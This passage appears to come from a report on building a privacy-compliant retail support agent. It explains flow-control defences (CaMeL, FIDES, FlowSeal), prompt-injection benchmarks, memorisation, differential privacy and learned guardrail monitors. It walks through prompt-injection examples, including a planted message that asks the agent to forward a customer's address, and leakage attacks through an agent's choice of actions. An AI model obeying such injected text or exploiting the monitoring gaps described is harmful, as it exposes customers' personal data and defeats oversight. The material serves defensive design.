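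The retailer can estimate its own rate before launch by running the monitor over recorded conversations. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* acknowledges that an alarm in its own replays is only a proxy for lost usefulness, because nobody reran the blocked task. After a clear refusal, an agent may verify the customer and finish the job, or it may give up, and the retailer can learn which is more common only by running a live test.

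## Restricting where personal data can go

A monitor that checks only the order of tool calls cannot enforce the retailer's address rule, because that rule restricts where data go. Information-flow control uses software to label data by origin and sensitivity and block any transfer prohibited for data with those labels. This can guarantee that data go only where the rules allow, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, but it can't establish that the agent needed the data.

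### Labels, combinations and checks

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of the company's prototypes, divides the method into three steps. First, the software labels every piece of data that reaches the agent. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the source is trusted.

When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels in the most cautious way. The result counts as trusted only if every source was trusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result:

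readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the data's label, which lists the people who may read it. The call may run only if every recipient is on that list (recipients ⊆ readers). In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer her email. Priya has sent her a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without approval.

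Suppose a customer verifies her identity with the retailer's agent and asks why her parcel is late. The agent opens her order, as the identity rule allows, and then reads the messages the shop has received about it. One contains a request to forward her address to an outside mailbox. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in data the agent will read, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction.

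The order tool has labelled the address with the reader set {courier}, and the mail tool has labelled the message untrusted. The model has read both, so everything it writes is untrusted and only the courier may receive it. Even if the attack succeeds in making the model output a call that emails the address to the mailbox, the check blocks the call because the mailbox's owner is not in {courier}. A policy that bars untrusted data from influencing consequential actions would also block it.

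The text's label depends on what the model had read, so the label would be the same even if the model turned the address into directions from the station. Neither check searches the email for an address.

The same caution makes the simple version impractical. After reading the address, the agent could write only to the courier, so it couldn't tell the customer that her parcel will come on Tuesday. The retailer could add her to the people allowed to read her address, but emails to anyone else would stay blocked for the rest of the conversation. Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping sensitive or untrusted data out of the main model's context.

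### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted content. CaMeL extends a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In it, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name without seeing them.

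This pattern still lets an attacker change the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, so anyone who can tamper with them can substitute a different address. The agent then follows its original plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the late parcel, the program might be:

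```
messages = read_messages(order=5081)
problem = ask_quarantined_model("Why is this parcel late?", messages)
send_email(recipient=courier, body=problem)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient and the tags on the text against the shop's policy. If the recipient came from an untrusted message, the interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask a person to approve it.

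If a malicious message takes full control of the quarantined model, it can cause the courier to receive a false explanation. But it cannot add a step that opens another order, or change the recipient, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the message. If the privileged model mistakenly plans to send an address to a marketing firm, only the policy check can stop it.

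All of this depends on the interpreter tracking every flow, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies flows that it misses. The interpreter updates labels only for the steps a program runs, although a skipped step can also reveal something about the secret that caused the program to skip it. The loop that retries failed plans is outside the tracked code, so each blocked attempt can reveal a little more. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because Python's dynamic typing and exceptions make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

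Garby and colleagues designed such a language and proved that every program in it, including programs that a model writes during a run, has a property called noninterference. This means that if two starting states differ only in secret data, an outsider sees each possible result with the same probability in both, except that whether a run finishes may still reveal something about the secret data. The guarantee therefore holds even when the model samples its output, as long as the program uses no approved exceptions and the tools label their data correctly. They checked the proof in Lean, the proof checker that LeanGuard also uses.

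### FIDES: hiding only what would tighten the label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing earlier results. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

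The retailer's order tool might return a parcel's status and an address. The model would receive the status and a placeholder such as "#address_1". It could pass the placeholder to the courier's tool, and the software would insert the real address just before the call. The conversation's label would not change, so the agent could still write to the customer.

Sometimes the model needs a fact about the hidden content, such as whether a message requests a new delivery date. It can query an isolated model that has no tools and limit the answer to yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence the next action even though the message is untrusted. A free-text answer could contain new instructions, so it stays restricted.

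FIDES can enforce both policies in the parcel example. Under the integrity policy, a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and the choice of its arguments depended only on trusted data. Under the confidentiality policy, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The confidentiality policy limits what an attacker can gain by influencing the agent, but it does not prevent that influence.

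Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the shop's data, and let g be the combined effect of a particular series of steps in a run:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ → g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The sign =ₗ means that an outsider can see no difference. In words, if two versions of the data differ only in their secrets, they still look the same to an outsider after the same steps. The proof treats the model as a deterministic function. A sampled model becomes one once its random draws are fixed, so the argument should hold for each possible set of draws.

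Explicit secrecy compares the effects of the same series of steps. If the agent emails a marketing firm only about customers who live in Lyon, the firm can learn a customer's city from the arrival of an email. Explicit secrecy does not prevent this, or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee over noninterference because noninterference would in effect prohibit the agent from taking publicly visible actions after it had read anything secret.

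They also assume that the user is trustworthy, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop. The retailer's users are strangers, and any of them may be an attacker. If the retailer labelled their messages untrusted, the integrity policy would block every refund a customer asked for. So the retailer would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality policy and the identity rule to protect other customers.

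In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. This release brings FIDES closer to the "state of the art" that Article 25 requires controllers to consider, although an experimental feature is weak evidence of an established practice.

### Security and task completion

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It contains 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks. Testers pair each user task with every attack in the same setting, then measure how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

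Costa and colleagues ran their tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none had broken a policy. They had also labelled as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack uses, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. It doesn't measure how often a business would get the labels wrong.

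The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The average across the four settings falls from about 84% for the unchecked agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of these failures are by design, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or looked at data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

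CaMeL also reduced task completion in later tests by other researchers. *AgentSys* reports that with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed 30% of tasks, compared with 64% for an undefended agent.

*AgentSys* (2026) attributes the drop to CaMeL's rigid execution paths. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with the newer GPT-5.2, and completion fell from 67% to 38% when they turned on CaMeL's policies. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans before it reads. Its flow control removed the last four successful attacks, leaving none in 949 runs, but cut task completion from 53% to 29%, mostly because plans passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required trusted input.

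Better designs can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested ten defences on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Its own system, Data Flow Control, completed 61% of tasks and let no attacks through, while CaMeL was among the defences that let few attacks through but completed few tasks. When Data Flow Control blocks a call, it sends the agent a message naming the constraint that failed. This improved task completion, but a generic message did not.

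A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is less informative than it used to be. *APPA* (2026) leaves the benchmark out of its evaluation because frontier models now resist its standard attacks without any defence. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack, the attack needs actions that a plan for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading generally defeats those attacks, whether or not the labels work. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence for flow control than these scores, and the benchmarks are most useful for measuring how much it hampers agents.

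### Leaks that the labels miss

Free text is difficult because one message can contain both permitted and forbidden facts. Suppose a customer writes, "Please leave the parcel at 12 Mill Lane, as I'm in hospital until Friday." The courier is allowed to see the address but doesn't need to know about the hospital. A single label for the whole message either blocks the address or releases both facts. Database fields can each have their own label, but a person or program has to divide a sentence before its parts can be labelled separately.

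*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that checks every attempt to write or share data. Fixed rules handle the labels and destinations. When a check requires a judgement about meaning, an isolated language model compares the proposed text with the protected records. The requester cannot talk the agent out of running the check, but the model can still misjudge the text, so this part of the protection is statistical rather than guaranteed by construction. Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

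An agent can also reveal information through its choice of actions. Shim and colleagues describe an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a list of real and invented records. The agent never writes out a secret, but the records it refuses to delete show which ones are real. An agent that relied on instructions about consent leaked between 44% and 76% of items under this and two other new attacks. In tests of the clean-up attack on live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 35% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal. This result is encouraging but doesn't rule out every leak of this kind.

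Labels can also be wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. The retailer might label everything in its order database as trusted because it owns the database, even though customers write the delivery instructions. An attacker could then put a prompt injection in those instructions, and the integrity policy would treat it as the shop's own text. If a classifier assigns the labels, it will get some of them wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the resulting risk.

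Most useful systems need exceptions. Garby and colleagues let their agent mark selected untrusted data as acceptable, a step they call endorsement. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs with endorsement available. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Once the agent had permission to act on the file, the labels provided no way to tell a genuine bill from a false one.

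A policy that makes an exception for single bits, such as yes-or-no answers, needs to limit how many it releases. One such answer about a hidden address reveals little, but 20 can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities.

Human approval has its own weakness. People who see constant requests start to approve them without reading, which Willison calls user fatigue. If 2% of the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations needed approval, its staff would face 400 requests a day. Naming the data and the new recipient in each request would help, but the guarantee would still depend on the staff's attention.

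### Permitted flows and unnecessary data

Even perfect labels would not enforce the necessity rule. If a customer asks about the returns policy and the agent sends her address to the courier, the check passes because the courier is a permitted recipient, even though the transfer was unnecessary. The agent could also read her date of birth without sending it anywhere, in which case no forbidden flow would occur, but the retailer would still have processed data it did not need.

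The AEPD warns that an agent with a badly configured access policy may use excessive or outdated information, including details of third parties in emails and meeting minutes. It recommends limits on the agent's tools and their arguments. These limits apply before the data reach the model, whereas a flow check on outgoing messages happens too late to stop the model from reading data it doesn't need.

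CaMeL and FIDES help with data minimisation by limiting which models see the data. Willison points out that the company hosting CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request but not the tools' results. The quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer. In FIDES, the main model can pass on an address without seeing it. But in both systems the software has already fetched the data, and the retailer still needs a reason for fetching them.

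For addresses, the retailer can instead build a courier tool that accepts an order number, looks up the address itself and sends it only to the contracted courier. The agent then never receives the address from the database, so it cannot forward it even if an attacker misleads the model. This gives a stronger guarantee than tracking the address through a conversation, and it takes less work. It doesn't cover addresses that customers type into the chat, so the retailer would still need flow control or a limit on outgoing messages for those.

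### The Rule of 2

Many businesses will not have a full system of labels. The AEPD offers a simpler test, the Rule of 2, which comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, a programming language that allows memory errors, and high privilege. The AEPD dates the rule to 2021, but Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, says the project added it in 2019.

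Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea to prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta also drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison notes that the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's version also covers harmful changes.

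The AEPD's version permits the same three pairs. If an agent reads uncontrolled information and can access sensitive data, it must not act automatically. If it can access sensitive data and acts automatically, it must use only information whose integrity and security the controller can guarantee. If it reads uncontrolled information and acts automatically, it must not have access to sensitive or personal data.

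The retailer's agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' messages, opens orders and sends email. It has to read customers' messages, but the retailer could split it into one agent that answers general questions without access to orders, and another that opens orders but needs approval before it sends anything. In its example of an email assistant, Meta also accepts limiting email to trusted recipients instead of requiring approval. For the retailer, this would mean enforcing the address rule at the mail tool.

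The Rule of 2 reduces risk but does not eliminate it. Parts of it can rest on guarantees, since an agent with no route to private data cannot disclose it, whatever the model does. But when an agent waits for human approval, its safety depends on that person's judgment, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Chromium's engineers also treat their version as a working policy, listing existing code that breaks it and concentrating on preventing new violations.

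Some permitted pairs are also dangerous. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things can cause harm even without access to private data. Meta says its rule is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis. Controllers must separately consider whether data are accurate and necessary, and whether special protections apply, such as those for children. An agent that reads only the retailer's own verified records and emails couriers automatically would satisfy the rule. It could still attach the wrong customer's address to a parcel, or send the courier a date of birth the delivery didn't require.

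## Personal data inside the model: privacy proofs, erasure and accuracy

Monitors and flow labels control what an agent does with data it receives during a conversation, but not what the model learned beforehand. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its model (continues its training) on a year of customer conversations. A stranger later asks whom to call about a late parcel, and the model gives the mobile number of a customer who complained often that year. The agent called no tool, so the monitor has nothing to check. The number also has no label, because it came from the model's weights rather than from a tool or a message.

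The model might also make up statements about a customer that have no basis in any record. Developers can limit memorisation with a mathematical guarantee, although this usually takes more computation and weakens the model's performance. They have no comparable guarantee against false statements.

### How readily models repeat personal data

Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. Larger models memorise more, and all models are more likely to memorise text that appears often.

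In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repeating personal data in fine-tuning data affects how often a model reveals it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, with each item appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded an item and checked whether the model produced the item. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the items that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of the items that appeared ten times but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. A retailer therefore cannot use tests on one model to decide how many repetitions are safe for another.

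The test favoured the attacker, who knew the preceding text and used the same prompt format as in training. But a regular customer's phone number could easily appear 20 times in a shop's records.

### A guarantee that depends on randomness

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, applied it to neural networks, using this definition:

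Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, d and d′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of models that training might produce. Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows a small probability that the limit set by ε fails. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, so it could learn nothing from its data. A procedure that published one record picked at random from a million would satisfy the formula with a δ of one in a million, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

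Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and let S be the set of models that would reveal a certain customer's phone number when asked. If the chance of getting such a model without her conversation in the training data is one in a million, adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. Because the limit is a multiple of the original chance, it gives little protection when that chance is already high. If the chance was 10%, perhaps because her number is on a public website, the limit is 74%, plus δ.

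This is a guarantee by construction because the proof covers every dataset and every set of outcomes, without relying on estimates from test runs. But the guarantee is a limit on a probability, and it requires randomness. A deterministic procedure that learned anything from its data would be certain to produce different models from some pair of neighbouring datasets, which would break the limit.

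### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, software computes a gradient for each record, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the weights so that the model predicts that record better. It averages the gradients of a batch of records, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process many times. Abadi and colleagues change the averaging step:

g̃ = (1/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

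L is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of record i, and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The division, called clipping, limits each gradient's length to C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No record can then change the sum by more than C. The last term adds random noise, scaled to C, to hide any single record's remaining influence.

Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the software keeps a running total of the privacy loss. In one example with 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.26, whereas the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training. A better proof can therefore give a stronger guarantee for the same model.

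Clipping gradients without adding noise does not provide the guarantee. When Noor and colleagues tried it, Llama revealed fewer of the items that appeared 20 times but all of those that appeared 50 times. Gemma 3 revealed 83% of the items that appeared 50 times, more than it did without clipping. With noise and an ε of 5, none of the four models revealed any items in 9,600 attempts, or when the researchers sampled ten answers per item.

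### Several records about one person

The definition protects one record, but a customer may have many. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule that if a person contributes k records, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table applies this rule to the phone number, using an ε of 2 per record and a starting chance of one in a million. It leaves out δ.

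| Records about the customer | Largest factor | Limit on the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | none |

With seven records, the simple rule no longer limits the chance at all. Tighter calculations exist for this kind of training, but protection still weakens with each record. The simple rule also gives no useful limit for items that appeared 50 times in the experiment by Noor and colleagues. No attack on those items succeeded in the test, but the rule would not have guaranteed that result.

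In real data, the number of records per person varies widely. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, Chua and colleagues counted an average of 13.2 messages per sender, a median of 2 and a maximum of 5,049. They address this by protecting each user instead of each record. One method keeps at most k records from each user. Another averages the gradients of a user's records and clips the average, so a customer with 300 conversations can influence a training step no more than a customer with one.

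This protection makes the model worse at predicting text. Chua and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without the protection, 28.5 at an ε of 8 and 35.2 at an ε of 1.

The retailer would also have to know which records belong to the same person. OpenDP's *The Local Model* gives the example of a taxi passenger who opens a new account for every trip. Protecting each account then protects that passenger little more than protecting each trip. The retailer would have the same problem with guests who order without an account and with people who appear in other customers' messages, such as a neighbour who takes in parcels.

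### VaultGemma

Google trained a complete language model this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats these copies as separate units, so under the simple rule it would not usefully limit what the model learned from a document included seven times.

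Google's researchers tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its next 50 tokens with those in the original. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had shown some.

VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3, a model of similar size. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 answered 40%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 39% against Gemma 3's 61%. Google's researchers likened its performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

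A retailer is therefore more likely to take a capable ordinary model and fine-tune it privately. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. But private fine-tuning can reduce a model's accuracy. One of the tests Noor and colleagues used was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With private training at an ε of 5, accuracy fell from 79% to 47% for Llama and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2.

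Private fine-tuning would protect the retailer's customers but not the people whose data the supplier used to build the original model. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Similarly, a privacy guarantee for the original model does not cover data added in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy protection, it revealed 46% of the items that had appeared 50 times in the new data.

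### Data the agent receives while it works

Guarantees about training do not protect the order that an agent opens during a conversation. The address in the order enters the model's input in full, and a privately trained model can copy it into a reply as easily as any other model. The monitor, the flow labels and narrow tools have to prevent this.

Some researchers add noise to the input as well. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses local differential privacy, which randomises data before the user sends them. This suits tasks that tolerate some distortion, but not tasks that need exact data, such as giving a courier an address.

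Conversations can also become training data later. If the retailer fine-tuned its model every month on all the conversations it had kept, with an ε of 2 each time, the total ε for a customer's record after a year would be 24 by simple addition, which is far too high to be a useful limit. The retailer could use each conversation only once, or set one privacy budget for the whole year.

### Does a model contain personal data?

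If a model contains personal data, merely storing it counts as processing under the GDPR, and people may have rights over the model itself. Regulators have disagreed about this.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. It gives the example of an invented person, Mia Müller, whose name reaches the model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and says the model learns only how likely such fragments are to follow one another. The authority contrasts these fragments with the identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, which are meant to point to a particular person or thing.

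The HmbBfDI accepted that attackers can sometimes extract training data, particularly from fine-tuned models. But it doubted that this proves the model stores personal data, since attacks take skill and money, may be illegal, and require the original training data to confirm the result. It concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs but not for the model. It also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model even if the developer broke the law in training it.

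Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the general claim, saying that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

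The EDPB also expects a company that uses another developer's model to assess whether it was trained lawfully. If the model still contains personal data, authorities should consider whether that assessment was appropriate. The company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

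Nolte and colleagues go further than the EDPB and argue that some language models are personal data. They say the form of storage doesn't matter, because a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read a person's identity from its raw contents.

The HmbBfDI appears to have given up its earlier view. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it did so expressly at a hearing in Cologne on Meta's use of personal data to train AI. This was a statement in court, not a ruling on the question.

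The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better. Llama's fragments were enough to reproduce 95% of the contact details that appeared 20 times in its training data. The argument about effort is particularly weak for a retailer that fine-tunes its own model, because the retailer has both the model and the data needed to check the output, but it is stronger for a member of the public who has only a chat window.

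Differential privacy could help a developer show that a model is anonymous, but a low ε would not be enough to prove it. The EDPB asks whether personal data is likely to be extracted, while ε only limits how much one record can increase that likelihood.

### Erasing one person

A customer may ask the retailer to erase her data after some of her conversations were used for fine-tuning. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may spread such data across its parameters, so the retailer cannot simply delete her data from the model.

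The most reliable method is to delete her conversations and retrain the model from a point before it was trained on them, so that her records cannot influence the new model. Few companies could retrain a large model for every request, since even the small VaultGemma needed 100,000 training steps on 2,048 specialised chips. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. If the retailer keeps its fine-tuning in a separate set of small additional weights, as Noor and colleagues did, it can discard that set each month and train a new one without the data of people who have asked for erasure.

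This still depends on finding all of her data, including other customers' messages that mention her. It also cannot remove anything the supplier's original model learned about her.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by changing the existing weights so that the model no longer produces certain information. Nolte and colleagues show how a related technique, fact editing, can fail. They used the editing method MEMIT to change the answer that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gave about the surname of the president of the United States. The edited model gave the new answer to the test prompt and still answered an unrelated question as before. But it gave the old answer to a differently worded question about the president, because the old information was still in the model and the edit had changed its response to only some wordings.

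This example shows why passing a test prompt is weak evidence of erasure, although one example on an older model can't establish how often the problem occurs. An auditor would have to try many wordings and could still miss the one that reveals the data. The auditor also can't rely on statistical scores that detect whether a record was in the training data. Noor and colleagues found that such scores were poor at predicting which items a model would reveal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of them reached 0.69 and another only 0.54.

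Filtering the customer's name out of replies would hide the information without erasing it. Private training is a partial alternative, because the resulting model would have been almost as likely without her record in the training data. But nobody has settled whether this satisfies a right to erasure, and the argument weakens if the data includes many of her conversations.

### The accuracy rule

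The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies to an agent's replies whether or not the model itself contains personal data, since even the HmbBfDI's paper says that outputs can contain it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. The privacy organisation noyb has taken up the case. ChatGPT also falsely listed an American law professor among legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Erasure would not have prevented either statement, because there was no false record to erase.

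A language model chooses likely words, and a likely sentence may be false. A theoretical result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala makes part of this precise. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, summarise it as:

f_gen ≳ MF − Mis

Here f_gen is the rate at which the model generates false statements, MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and Mis measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies of facts. The sign ≳ means "at least roughly". The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the data missed. A well-calibrated model leaves some probability for those missing facts, but it cannot distinguish them from plausible falsehoods. If 20% of facts of some kind appear only once, such a model can be expected to generate falsehoods of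 that kind at least about 20% of the time. Most facts about private individuals are this rare.

This does not prove that every system must make false statements. A program that only copies fields from a database makes nothing up, and the formula allows for a model whose probabilities differ from the real frequencies in a way that reduces errors. The retailer can give its model the customer's record and tell it to rely on that, which should prevent many errors. But no known design guarantees that free text about people will be true, and the model might still read "refund pending" and write "your refund has been paid".

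Private training can make this worse. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the original articles supported. For articles on AI, the share was 43% for the privately trained VaultGemma and 52% for Gemma 3. For science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was not trained on them. The noise added in private training spreads probability over more words, some of them wrong. In a separate experiment, models trained with an ε of 13 or less learned no invented facts, even when a fact appeared 900 times.

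The retailer can limit this conflict by fine-tuning for tone and procedure and keeping facts about customers in the database. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not significantly disrupt the knowledge already in a model, so it would mainly hinder the learning of new facts, which the agent should look up anyway.

According to Li and colleagues, the Swedish authority similarly recommends giving models retrieved documents, setting confidence thresholds and using human review. These steps reduce errors but don't eliminate them. Li and colleagues add that greater accuracy creates another danger, because people who rarely see a mistake stop checking. The retailer could reduce that danger by showing the customer the database entry beside any statement about her account, so she can notice an error and ask for a correction.

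## Learned guardrails and their measured errors

Monitors, flow labels and private training cannot decide whether the agent needs a particular piece of data to help a customer, because that depends on the meaning of the customer's message. A learned guardrail is a model trained to make such judgements. It takes an input, an output or a proposed action, usually with a written policy, and returns a verdict. The retailer can use it to apply rules that no formula captures, but gets an error rate instead of a proof, and that rate can rise sharply when somebody tries to trick the guardrail.

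### A broken bottle

Suppose the retailer's table of purposes lets the agent read a date of birth for wine orders, and a customer writes that one of her bottles arrived broken. Her age has nothing to do with the breakage, but the table permits the agent to read her date of birth because the conversation concerns a wine order. The agent would make the same tool call before selling her the wine, so a program that compares calls with the table would allow both. Adding rows to the table would not cover every conversation. A language model that reads her message can probably recognise that her age is irrelevant.

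### From a proposed action to a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The agent normally asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, fixed rules allow simple actions, such as reading a file, and a classifier decides whether to allow riskier ones.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, in which the agent might argue for a bad action, or the tools' results, which might contain an attacker's text. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier therefore cannot check whether the number came from a query or the agent made it up.

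The retailer could copy most of this design and give its guardrail the customer's messages, the proposed call and the policy. But auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised, and a customer may write a message to mislead the guardrail.

Developers can build a guardrail by giving a general-purpose model a written policy, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or by fine-tuning a model on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden actions. Many guardrails score each action, and the software blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Auto mode gets a similar effect by using two stages with different instructions. The first stage is fast, answers yes or no, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

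When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. Refusals need these safeguards because they change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compared 389 runs of an agent with and without a guardrail. The guardrail stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when it was on.

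### Missed violations and false alarms

A missed violation occurs when a guardrail allows an action that breaks the rule, and a false alarm when it flags an action that doesn't. Each has its own rate:

miss rate = P(allowed | the action breaks the rule)

false-alarm rate = P(flagged | the action is permitted)

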